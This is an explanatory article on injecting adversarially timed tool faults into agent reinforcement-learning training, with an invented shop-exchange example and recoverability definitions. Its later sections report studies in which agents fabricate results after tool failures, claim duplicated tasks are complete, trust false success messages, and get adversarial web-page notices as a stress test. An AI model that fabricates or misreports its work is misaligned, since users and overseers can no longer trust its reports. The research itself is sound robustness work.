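# Keeping Adversarially Timed Faults Recoverable in Agent Training

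## How faults are injected into agent training, and who picks the moment

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a system to see how it copes or to make it cope better. Engineers have long done this to computers and, more recently, to live internet services, and researchers now do it to language-model agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, pursues a goal by calling tools to do things like query a database, send a web request, book a flight or charge a card. These tools can fail when a server times out, a permission lapses or a search returns last week's data. Agents that do well with flawless tools often do much worse with faulty ones. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, ran seven models on ten sets of tasks, and tool failures lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 pairings, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

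The obvious remedy is to make tools fail during training too. A fixed rule, random choice, or an adversary can decide which fault to inject and when. The adversary is a program or model that may itself learn where a fault does the most harm. A learning adversary can find weaknesses that a fixed rule or random choice would rarely hit. But if it is rewarded only when the agent fails, its best strategy is to make the task impossible, and an agent learns little from an impossible task.

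### How an agent learns from its attempts

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the instruction and everything that has happened so far, writes a tool call, and receives a response. It repeats this until it gives a final answer or runs out of permitted steps. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final outcome. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the responses it received in one episode. It shows the state of the world only through those responses, so if a shop's database holds an order that no response mentioned, the agent does not know about it.

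Reinforcement learning trains the agent on outcomes rather than demonstrations. *Belayer* (2026) describes the usual cycle for agents, in which the model produces trajectories, a reward computation scores them, and an optimisation step updates the model's parameters. The updated model then produces new trajectories. In many setups the reward comes only at the end of a trajectory, when a checker inspects the result and gives, say, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

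A single reward of 1 carries little information, because the task may have been easy. Many training methods therefore have the agent attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts with one another. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, set out the standard version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each attempt receives an advantage

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

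where *r* is the attempt's own reward, *μ* the mean reward of the group and *σ* the group's standard deviation. The update makes the actions in trajectories with a positive advantage more probable and those in trajectories with a negative advantage less probable, and a clipping rule keeps any one update from changing the model too much.

Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds in six. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure has an advantage of about −1.73. The update therefore strongly discourages whatever the agent did differently in the two failures. If all eight attempts had succeeded, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the task would contribute nothing to the update.

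### Where a fault enters, and what kinds there are

A fault is a deliberate disturbance of a tool call, its response or the data behind it. Developers usually introduce faults through a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Every call passes through this layer, so a developer can disturb one call without changing the agent or the tools. The layer can block the call and return an error, so the tool never runs, or let the tool run and alter the response before the agent receives it.

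*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a layer of this kind for testing agents before release. It works with any tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent first does its task with working tools while AgentCheck stores each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the call number. The agent then repeats the task with the stored responses, except at one chosen tool and call number, where the layer returns a faulty response. If the agent leaves the recorded path, its new calls go to the live tools. Because only that one response was changed, a developer can trace the point where the two runs diverge to the fault, then try a repair and test it against the same fault. For the weakest of the five agents tested, a wrapper that automatically retried failed calls raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from 3 in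 10 to 10 in 10. The wrapper did not help with outdated data, where the agent passed 4 in 10 scenarios without it and 3 in 10 with it.

Explicit errors and silent faults differ in what the agent can see. An explicit error comes with a message, such as a timeout notice or an access refusal. A silent fault returns a wrong response that looks normal, such as half a list, an old price, or somebody else's record. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, placed one fault in each of about 1,300 multi-step episodes and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, since the same agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

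An agent that misses a silent fault may state a wrong answer as fact. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found this in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned truncated data. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs, either reporting that the data were unavailable or giving no result.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears by itself, so a retry can succeed. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone outside the episode repairs the cause. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults by both duration and visibility, which gives four kinds. An agent should retry after a transient timeout, but after a permanent one it should use a different tool, or stop if there is none. An agent has to notice a silent fault before it can respond, and models' recovery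 rate in that study was around 37% lower under silent faults.

How often each kind of fault occurs in practice is hard to say. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool responses across nine public benchmarks and counted 24,510 errors, or about 14%, but that count leaves out silent faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used bug reports instead, classifying 57,240 discussion threads from public tool projects. In the resulting mix of faults, 91.3% were permanent and 71.2% were explicit errors. The paper treats this mix as a stress test rather than an estimate, because people seldom report faults that go away on their own. An agent trained on these proportions would see very few faults that a retry can fix.

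### Three ways to choose the moment

The same fault can do much more damage at some points in an episode than at others. In the *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) experiments, disturbances in the middle of a trajectory lowered most models' performance more than early or late ones did. One explanation in the paper is that an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, while in the middle it acts confidently on what it has gathered and mistakes a bad response for a good one.

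The simplest way to choose the moment is to fix it in advance. Kraishan's layer injects one fault, at the first suitable call at or after a set point in the conversation, and every later call behaves normally, so the agent always has a chance to recover. Zhu and colleagues attach the fault to a named tool on the shortest path to the solution and fix the faulty response as well, so every model meets the same obstacle. Fixed faults make comparisons fair, which suits testing, but in training an agent that meets the same fault at the same place every time may learn where to expect it. The fault may also never fire. Two of Kraishan's four faults could fire only when the agent called a particular tool, and in more than a quarter of their trials the agent never called it.

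Sampling faults at random avoids a fixed pattern. It follows domain randomization, a robotics method that varies the simulator's friction, lighting and sensor noise widely in training, so that the real world is less likely to fall outside the conditions the robot trained on. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this method to tool use. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues draw a new outcome for every tool call, with a 60% chance that the call goes through undisturbed. They acknowledge that this is severe. In a task of six calls, the chance that all six go through undisturbed is under 5% (0.6⁶).

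Chen, Cai and colleagues disturb at most half of the attempts at any task. They compute advantages for disturbed and undisturbed attempts separately, so that an attempt with a broken tool is compared only with other disturbed attempts. When the gap in success rate between the two groups falls below 5 percentage points, they make the disturbances harder and more frequent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.2% on retail tasks with noise, against 37.7% for the same model trained with the underlying algorithm alone. Random faults therefore help, but they aren't targeted at the particular agent's weaknesses, and many hit calls where it already copes.

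An adversary can learn when to inject a fault. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained one for agents that fill in web forms. Its faults are misleading notices on a web page rather than broken tools, but the choice of moment works the same way. The adversary reads the goal and the first page, then proposes a notice and the step at which it should appear. The training program replays the agent's successful runs up to that step, inserts the notice and lets the agent continue. The adversary earns a reward only if a previously successful run now fails, because rewarding every failure would also credit it with mistakes the agent makes unaided. Training alternates between the adversary and the agent, so the attacks change as the agent improves. After training on self-adjusting tasks and then against this adversary, the agent completed 57.5% of tasks under the learned attacks,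 up from 48.1%.

Hashmi and colleagues do not check that a task is still feasible after the notice appears. Their simulator, a language model that predicts the next page, sometimes removes a control that the task needs. The adversary then gets the same reward for a form that cannot be completed as for successfully deceiving the agent.

### The exchange task

A small example shows what is at stake. Both the task and all its figures are invented. A customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item, and the agent must make six calls in this order:

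1. look up the customer's order;
2. check that the replacement is in stock;
3. reserve the replacement;
4. cancel the old order, which no later call can undo;
5. place the new order;
6. confirm the exchange to the customer.

The episode allows 10 calls, which leaves the agent 4 to spare. It succeeds if, at the end, the old order is gone, exactly one new order exists and the customer has a confirmation. The agent in training, called the protagonist, succeeds in 95% of episodes without a fault. An adversary can choose among three faults, and a stronger agent's performance under each serves as a measure of what is possible.

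| Fault | What happens | Protagonist succeeds | Stronger agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The stock check at step 2 times out; a retry works | 90% | 100% |
| B | After step 4, ordering fails permanently, and there is no other route | 0% | 0% |
| C | The shop places the order at step 5, but the response is lost | 30% | 80% |

Fault A uses up one spare call, and the protagonist nearly always recovers. Fault B leaves the customer without the old order, and none of the protagonist's six remaining calls can restore it or get a new one.

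Fault C is subtle because the agent sees the same timeout at step 5 that it would see if the order had never reached the shop. If it orders again, the customer gets two replacements. If it gives up, the customer gets no confirmation. It should use one spare call to look up the customer's orders again, find the new one there and go on to step 6. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested real agents on faults of this type, where a write takes effect but its acknowledgement is lost, and told them to perform every action exactly once. The strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes and weaker models in 18%. Across all the faults Li tested, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

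If the adversary is rewarded whenever the protagonist fails, training drives it towards fault B, which causes failure in every episode, compared with 70% for fault C and 10% for fault A. But the protagonist can't learn to recover from B, because no strategy finishes the task after that fault. It can learn much more from C, since the stronger agent succeeds after that fault 80% of the time and the protagonist only 30%. Choosing evenly at random among the three faults would put B in a third of the faulted episodes, whereas this adversary would eventually choose B in nearly all of them.

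## What makes a fault recoverable

Faults B and C in the exchange task occur at almost the same point, just after the agent has cancelled the old order, but the agent can still complete the exchange only after C. A fault is recoverable if some strategy, using only what the agent can observe, can still finish the task within the remaining steps. More precisely, a fault at step *t*, with *h* calls left and up to *k* further faults possible, is recoverable at level *q* if some such strategy finishes the task with probability at least *q*.

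A strategy is any rule that picks the next call from the instruction and the responses so far. It may toss a coin, and it need not resemble anything the current agent does. But it can't use knowledge that the agent lacks. Someone who knew that fault C had occurred would simply send the confirmation and be done. The agent can't tell a lost response from a lost order, and a strategy that suits one of these situations may fail in the other, so the definition has to judge it on both:

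*R*(*h*, *k*) = max over strategies of [ min over situations and further faults of Pr(success within *h* calls) ]

The fault is recoverable at level *q* if *R*(*h*, *k*) ≥ *q*. The situations are the one the fault left behind and every other one the training set-up could produce with the same observations. Each of these others counts only if an agent that knew everything could still finish the task in it. Without that condition, C would count as unrecoverable just because a permanent failure like B might begin with the same timeout.

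The agent's options after the timeout at step 5 compare as follows, given five calls left and no further faults. No call in this shop can withdraw a new order, so a duplicate order is permanent.

| Strategy after the timeout | Success if the order arrived (fault C) | Success if it never arrived | Guaranteed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order again at once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confirm at once | 1 | 0 | 0 |
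| Toss a coin between the two | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Look up the orders, then act | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So *R*(5, 0) = 1, but only because the agent can check before it retries.

### Calls left, further faults and chance

Fault C normally hits the fifth call of ten, which leaves *h* = 5. To check, the agent needs at most three calls to look up the orders, place one if it is missing, and confirm. If it had wasted three of its spare calls earlier, the same fault would leave *h* = 2, which is too few for the full check. The agent would have to guess, and the level would drop from 1 to ½.

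Safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep agents out of harm while they learn, has a similar concept of irrecoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is still safe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) adds a deadline, calling a state irrecoverable within a given number of steps if the system will become unsafe by then whatever the controller does. A car going fast on a slippery surface can be in such a state well before it hits anything. Both definitions concern reachability, meaning which states an agent can still reach or avoid.

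Recoverability requires more than avoiding disaster, however. After fault B, the agent can stop and tell the customer what went wrong without doing further harm, but the exchange remains unfinished. The safe-learning definitions also refer to the true state of the system, whereas a language-model agent must infer that state from its tool responses.

The level *q* is needed because "can finish the task" could mean anything from a tiny chance to certainty. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which even the best strategy has probability 0 of reaching the goal. Fault B leaves the agent in a dead end. A fault that leaves a 1% chance of success does not, but few developers would call it recoverable. Setting *q* = 1 is too strict, because any tool that occasionally fails for good would then make every fault unrecoverable.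 The paper gives the example of an expedition up Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of a fatal accident. In such cases, the paper's objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and that maximum is the quantity to compare with *q*.

Suppose the further faults are timeouts on the order lookup, each of which uses up a call and clears on a retry. With five calls left after fault C, the agent can lose two to timeouts and still look up the orders, place an order if necessary and confirm. After a third timeout it has to guess, so *R*(5, 2) = 1 and *R*(5, 3) = ½. If a fault instead makes the lookup fail permanently, that one fault lowers the level to ½. The number *k* therefore means little unless the developer also states which faults it covers.

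Planning research has used a similar parameter for more than two decades. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, in *Synthesis of Fault Tolerant Plans for Non-Deterministic Domains*, call a plan *n*-fault tolerant if it is guaranteed to recover from up to *n* errors during execution. Domshlak, in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, places such plans between classical planning, which assumes that every action works, and contingent planning, which prepares for every possible outcome. Agent training needs the same kind of compromise, because an agent cannot recover if the number of faults is unlimited.

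### Reversible actions

Reversibility, which people often confuse with recoverability, is a property of an action. An action is reversible if later actions can undo its effect on stored data. Planning researchers have long studied how to find such actions. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, ask which sequences of actions an agent can undo to return to its earlier state, and which are committed choices. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) defines the strongest form of reversibility, in which one fixed sequence undoes the action from every possible state.

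An irreversible action prevents recovery only when it leaves the agent no way to reach the goal. In the exchange task, every successful run includes the irreversible cancellation at step 4. Fault C comes after the cancellation and is still recoverable because the agent doesn't need the old order back. Even fault B would be recoverable if the shop had a second ordering tool, though the cancellation would still be irreversible.

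*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when a developer ignores this difference. Its gate looks for a sequence of calls that would undo each proposed change, scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the change if no sequence scores well enough. On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate raised the average reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. It helped four weaker models with airline bookings, but in the retail domain it cut the average reward of one stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.383 to 0.173. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but one plausible reading is that an agent barred from irreversible actions can't complete tasks that require them. Kang and colleagues also caution that an undo sequence is only a hypothesis, since the undo calls might themselves fail.

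An agent can't always recover from an action it can undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses the example of a shopping agent. Putting an item in the cart takes one call to undo. If the agent has put the wrong item in the cart and has one call left, it can remove that item but can't then buy the right one.

Their example also shows why it matters how the agent undoes an action. Suppose the agent wants to withdraw an order and have the item back in its cart. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent cancels, searches again and adds it, at a cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must first return it at a cost of 10, for a total of 12. Adding the item may also fail because it has sold out, and then the agent has to search again. Assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed, the agent will get the item back in its cart, but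 no fixed number of calls is sure to be enough, so an agent limited to ten may run out first. Canonaco and colleagues looked for undo procedures for 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. They found procedures with a fixed worst-case cost for 383 actions, and procedures with no upper limit on cost for 506. All but two of the 506 came from a single benchmark domain, so these proportions are weak evidence about tools in general.

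For language-model agents, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file or querying a database.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a file undoes creating it.
- *Compensable* actions have no inverse, but the agent can make up for them. It can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket and pay the fee.
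- *Irreversible* actions have no remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost, such as a settled payment.

The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of its available tools that are classed as idempotent or reversible. Zhai and colleagues developed it for a different problem, users changing their instructions while the agent is working. They prove that if a compensable action conflicts with the new instructions, the agent can't avoid the cost of compensating, and that if an irreversible action does, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes. It applies only to actions that conflict with the goal, so it doesn't cover the cancellation at step 4.

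They tested this with an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, and varied the ratio by changing which tools were available. When a revision arrived, their method undid work only from the first conflicting action onwards. It wasted 0.78 steps per run, against 11.41 for starting again, and a language-model judge gave the two methods similar scores, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The method scored 3.70 with a ratio of 1 and 2.92 with a ratio of 0.25. Some of that drop must come from something other than irreversibility, perhaps harder tasks, because an agent that knew the revised instructions from the start, and so had nothing to undo, also dropped, from 3.89 to 3.36.

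The four classes are more useful than the ratio for judging recoverability, because a developer can use them to identify calls that a fault could make harmful, such as a payment that the agent may send twice. The ratio is the same for every fault in a task. In the exchange task, three of the six tools either only read data (the order lookup and the stock check) or are reversible (the reservation, if the agent can release it). The agent can't exactly undo the changes made by the other three. The ratio is therefore 0.5 whether fault A, B or C occurs, although *R* is 1 after A and C and 0 after B. The ratio also leaves out the number of calls remaining and anything the agent doesn't know, such as a silent fault, which comes without notice, unlike a user's change of mind.

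### Solvable tasks and the current agent

A task is solvable if some strategy, starting from the first call, can complete it despite the faults. A fault is recoverable if some strategy can still complete the task from the agent's position when the fault occurs, which depends on what the agent has already done. With fault A, the timeout at the stock check, the whole task needs seven of the ten calls, so it is solvable. But if an agent needlessly repeats the order lookup four times, its stock check times out at the sixth call. It then has four calls left but needs five, so fault A is unrecoverable for this agent, even though it is the mildest of the three faults and the task is solvable.

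If an agent can recover from a fault at some point in a run, then the task with that fault is solvable, but a solvable task doesn't guarantee that the agent can still recover when the fault arrives. A developer who checks only solvability may therefore keep episodes in which recovery was already impossible. Whether that is bad for training depends on who used up the calls. An agent that wasted them itself might learn to use fewer, but it can't learn anything about recovering from the timeout.

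Whether a fault is recoverable is separate from how often the current agent recovers from it. After fault C, the protagonist fails more often than the stronger agent, while the strategy of checking first would never fail. Even a 100% failure rate could mean either that recovery is impossible or that the agent hasn't yet learned how to recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) criticises an earlier method that judges a state by how the agent's current policy would perform from there. That method marks some safe states as dead ends, especially in areas the agent has barely explored. The alternative is to judge each state by the best available behaviour, which is harder to estimate.

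Success can also mislead. An agent that always sends the confirmation after a timeout would complete every episode with fault C, because the order did arrive, but it would fail whenever the order had been lost. A developer who tested it only on fault C would conclude that it had learned to recover, when it had only learned to assume that the order arrived. The definition therefore judges a strategy on the look-alike situations as well.

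### Faults the agent can and cannot detect

An agent can detect a fault and still have no way to fix it, as with fault B, where every attempt to order returns a failure. It can also finish a task without noticing a fault, if the wrong value doesn't affect the task. Detection matters most for silent faults, where the agent's best action depends on a fact the tool has misreported.

Some silent faults leave no trace. Suppose the order lookup in the exchange task returned the wrong size, and neither the customer nor any other tool could supply the right one. An agent that trusts the record will fail, and one that distrusts it will fail whenever the record is correct. If there are two possible sizes, the best success rate an agent can guarantee is ½, by choosing at random, which is not a recovery skill.

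Most tools offer some way of checking, so it also matters whether the agent checks in time. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SSCBench*, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline tasks. They injected four silent faults, which moved a trip's return date earlier, changed the recorded payment type, swapped the option on an ordered item (such as its colour), or blocked a reservation change while reporting success. They admitted a case only after recording a continuation, using the normal tools and permissions, in which the agent received evidence against the false value before first using it. They collected 30 cases for each fault and ran five agent configurations on them, for a total of 1,191 runs.

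For each run, the researchers compared when the evidence appeared with when the agent first acted on the affected fact or told the customer about it. The evidence could arrive in time, too late, or never. Three reviewers labelled 120 of the runs by hand, and the automatic timing labels matched the final human ones in 66 of the 70 runs where they applied.

The blocked reservation change gave the most varied results. In the main analysis, which counts one run per case and agent, the agents relied on the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101 runs they had already seen that the reservation was unchanged, in 27 they saw it only afterwards, and in 57 they never saw it. Every case had a legal way to find out in time, so in those 57 runs the agent didn't look. The agents ranged from GPT-5.6 Luna, which re-read the reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs, to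 DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did so in none of its 30.

The wording of the interface also had a strong influence. When He and colleagues removed a cue that had prompted agents to re-read the reservation, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none. The agent ended up relying on the false message in all 115 runs, up from 76. By the benchmark's own criterion, the fault was equally detectable with and without the cue. A developer could easily attribute the change in results to a harder fault, when the agents had only lost a reminder.

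Agents often relied on a false value even when they had timely evidence against it. When the return date was altered, the same response showed the outbound flight leaving after the return, yet the agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. With the swapped item option, they relied on the false value in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence came early, and in 32 of 33 when it came late. He and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, since the agents determined when the evidence appeared. Agents that check early may be better in other ways too.

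An agent that detected every fault still wouldn't always recover. An outbound flight that leaves after the return shows that the return date is wrong, but not what it should be. Also, He and colleagues did not require the continuations they recorded to complete the task. An agent might therefore discover that its change to the reservation never took effect but have no working way to make the change. It could then tell the customer the truth and still fail the task.

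## When an unsolvable episode teaches nothing, and when it teaches something

After fault B, an agent that tells the customer the truth and an agent that invents an order number both fail to complete the exchange. If the checker gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else, both score 0, as does anything else the agent might try after that fault, so training does not favor the honest response over any other.

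### Why a group that always fails yields no update

Group-relative training scores each attempt against the average of its group, so eight attempts that all earn the same reward yield no update. Call such a group empty. If the eight attempts are independent and all meet the same fault, the chance of an empty group depends only on *p*, the agent's chance of success:

Pr(empty) = *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸

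For the exchange task this gives, in rounded figures:

| Fault | Protagonist succeeds (*p*) | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Group yields an update | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 66% | 34% | 0.05 |
| A | 90% | 0% | 43% | 57% | 0.09 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| C | 30% | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.21 |

Groups are often empty under fault A because the agent has little left to learn there. They are empty under B because the reward never varies. Nearly every group under C contains successes and failures to compare.

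The last column explains the pattern. In a group where a share *r̄* of the attempts succeed, the variance of the rewards is *r̄*(1 − *r̄*). *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) proves that this variance averages *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1)/*g* over many groups of size *g*. For groups of eight, that is seven eighths of the figure in the table.

The same product appears in the learning signal. Let *S* be the average direction of parameter change that makes the successful trajectories more probable, and *F* the same average for the failed ones. Only successes earn a reward, so the direction that raises the success rate fastest is ∇*p* = *pS*. The probabilities of all trajectories must still sum to 1, so *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* = 0. Combining the two equations gives

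∇*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *F*)

The agent learns from the contrast between its successes and failures, and this contrast gets the most weight when the success probability *p* is ½, because the agent then has plenty of both. After fault B, *p* is 0 whatever the model's parameters are, so ∇*p* is also 0. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the reward gives no information about how to improve.

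Group-relative training also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the *p*(1 − *p*) rule to its square root. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the update's size is then at most a constant times the group's standard deviation, which is also largest at an even split. The division magnifies rare successes too, but only if at least one attempt in the group succeeds. One success among eight has an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven failures has −0.38.

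A group of attempts that all earn the same reward can still change the model, because many developers add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates, so the training mostly held the model in place.

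### With a learned value estimate

Some training methods compare each attempt with a learned value estimate instead of a group average. The estimate is a model's prediction of the final reward from a given point in the episode. Suppose the adversary picks A, B and C equally often. The protagonist then succeeds in 40% of episodes, so an accurate estimate at the start is 0.4. An attempt that meets fault B gets an advantage of −0.4 at the start, even if the protagonist did everything right.

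So the update is now noise instead of zero. The noise cancels over many episodes, because the reward after B is 0 whatever the agent does, but in any single update it obscures what the agent could have learned from A and C. Group averages add the same kind of noise when attempts in one group meet different faults. If four attempts meet A and succeed while four meet B and fail, the first four get +1 and the other four get −1 for equally good work.

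### How much compute is lost

Let a fraction *u* of the episodes be unsolvable, and let each cost *c* times as much as a solvable one. They then consume this share of the compute:

*uc* / (*uc* + 1 − *u*)

Unsolvable episodes tend to be long. An agent that keeps retrying the order after fault B uses all ten calls, while one that recovers from A or C needs only seven, so *c*, the ratio of the two, is about 1.4. If B occurs in a third of the episodes, those episodes use 42% of the calls, and if it occurs in 90% of them, they use 93%. Useful groups also become rarer as B becomes more common. About one group in two yields an update when the three faults are equally frequent, but only about one in thirteen does when B is in 90% of groups and A and C share the rest.

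These losses add to those in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight and no injected faults, and found empty groups in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. These groups used over 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. As *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out, discarding attempts after generation doesn't save the tokens used to generate them. The paper credits Foster and colleagues (2025) with choosing tasks by *p*(1 − *p*) in advance, and Gao and colleagues (2025) with using a value model to find tasks near *p* = 0.5. Both methods need an estimate of *p* before the agent attempts the task.

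The waste may also make the final model worse, but this is less certain. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two training variants at successive checkpoints and found that relative performance was lower when a larger share of problems had no successful attempt (a correlation of −0.86). But a weaker model fails more problems anyway, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the performance gap those problems caused.

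A group in which every attempt fails does not prove that a task is unsolvable either. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups, and will fail 32 attempts in a row 19% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts, and all of them produced an update at some point in five training runs. Of these, 35 had at least as many updates as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so some tasks are hard to learn for reasons other than a missing signal.

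### Partial credit

Partial credit rewards an agent for the steps it completes, so failed attempts can receive different rewards. It can help a great deal with hard but solvable tasks. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that without it, 38% of their training tasks had no reward variance.

After an unrecoverable fault, however, partial credit can reward only what the agent did before the fault or in spite of it. Suppose each of the six steps in the exchange task earns one sixth of a point. In a group of eight attempts that would meet fault B, six cancel the old order but fail to place the new one, and score 4/6. The other two reserve the replacement but stop before cancelling, and score 3/6. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.072, so the six get an advantage of +0.58 and the two get −1.73.

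A group where six attempts finish the whole task and two fail would have the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a gap of one sixth of a point pushes the model as hard as the gap between success and failure. But the two attempts with negative advantage left the customer better off, with the old order still in place, so partial credit here teaches the agent to go on to the irreversible step. If all eight attempts cancel the order, they all score 4/6 and the group is empty again.

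A developer could instead score the customer's final state, giving more credit for an intact old order than for no order. That removes the perverse incentive, but the agent can't predict at step 4 that ordering will fail at step 5. Training on this score would make it less likely to cancel in general, including in the many episodes where cancelling is correct.

### Rewarding the agent for stopping

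In an unsolvable exchange, the agent can still notice that the order can't go through, stop, and tell the customer truthfully what happened. If the agent is rewarded for this, attempts at B earn different rewards and the group yields an update. However, the agent may learn to stop too soon.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 to any attempt that ends in an abstain action, and changes that reward to adjust how often the model abstains. A fixed reward makes stopping attractive whenever the agent's chance of finishing is lower than the reward. In the exchange task, the protagonist finishes only 30% of the time after fault C, so a reward of 0.5 for stopping would encourage it to give up on the fault it could learn most from.

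The agent also can't distinguish B from C when it sees the first timeout at step 5. The table gives the average reward of three strategies from that point, if B and C are equally likely:

| Rule for stopping | Stop at once | Carry on as now, never stopping | Look up the orders, retry if needed, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for any stop | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 for a stop after B only | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
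| 0.5 for a stop after B, once the agent has checked and retried | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The careful strategy in the right column earns the most under every rule. But training can reinforce only what the agent tries, so if the agent seldom checks, training will mostly compare the first two columns. Under the second and third rules, stopping at once earns more than carrying on. Once the agent always stops at once, all eight attempts in a group earn the same reward, so the group gives no training signal and the mistake goes uncorrected. Only the last rule avoids this problem, and it requires the training program to check whether the fault was recoverable and what the agent did before it stopped.

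Paired tasks help measure whether an agent has learned when to act and when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) defines abstention as a calibrated decision to withhold a critical action, and scores agents jointly on tasks where they should act and matching tasks where they shouldn't. B and C would make a good pair, since an agent that always stops fails C and an agent that never stops fails B.

### What agents do when a tool or a task fails

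Agents that reach a dead end sometimes invent a result or cheat instead of reporting it, and several test-time studies have measured how often. None of these studies trains a model, so they don't show what causes the behaviour.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 items in which the agent must call a tool that always returns something unusable. Retrying can't help, so the only correct response is to report the failure. On the 688 items where the requested value lay within the tool's stated purpose, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly 14.1% of the time, either presenting an unsupported value or blaming a restriction that didn't exist. The rate was 0.0% when the tool returned an explicit server error or timeout, and 45.3% when it reported success but had replaced the value with a "redacted" label.

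Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The change improved 92 items and worsened one. The model could evidently often detect that it had no usable value, and most of the improvement came from giving it an explicit place to report this.

Kaynar and colleagues studied faults the agent could recover from. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has eight tools that work on real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. It contains 30 multi-step tasks, each with a designed alternative route to the answer, and nine types of fault. Some faults clear on a retry half the time, and others never clear. Four agents attempted each task three times with every compatible fault, for 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one and marked it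 correct, a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure.

| Agent, from least to most fabrication | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that is good at recovering isn't necessarily honest about failure.

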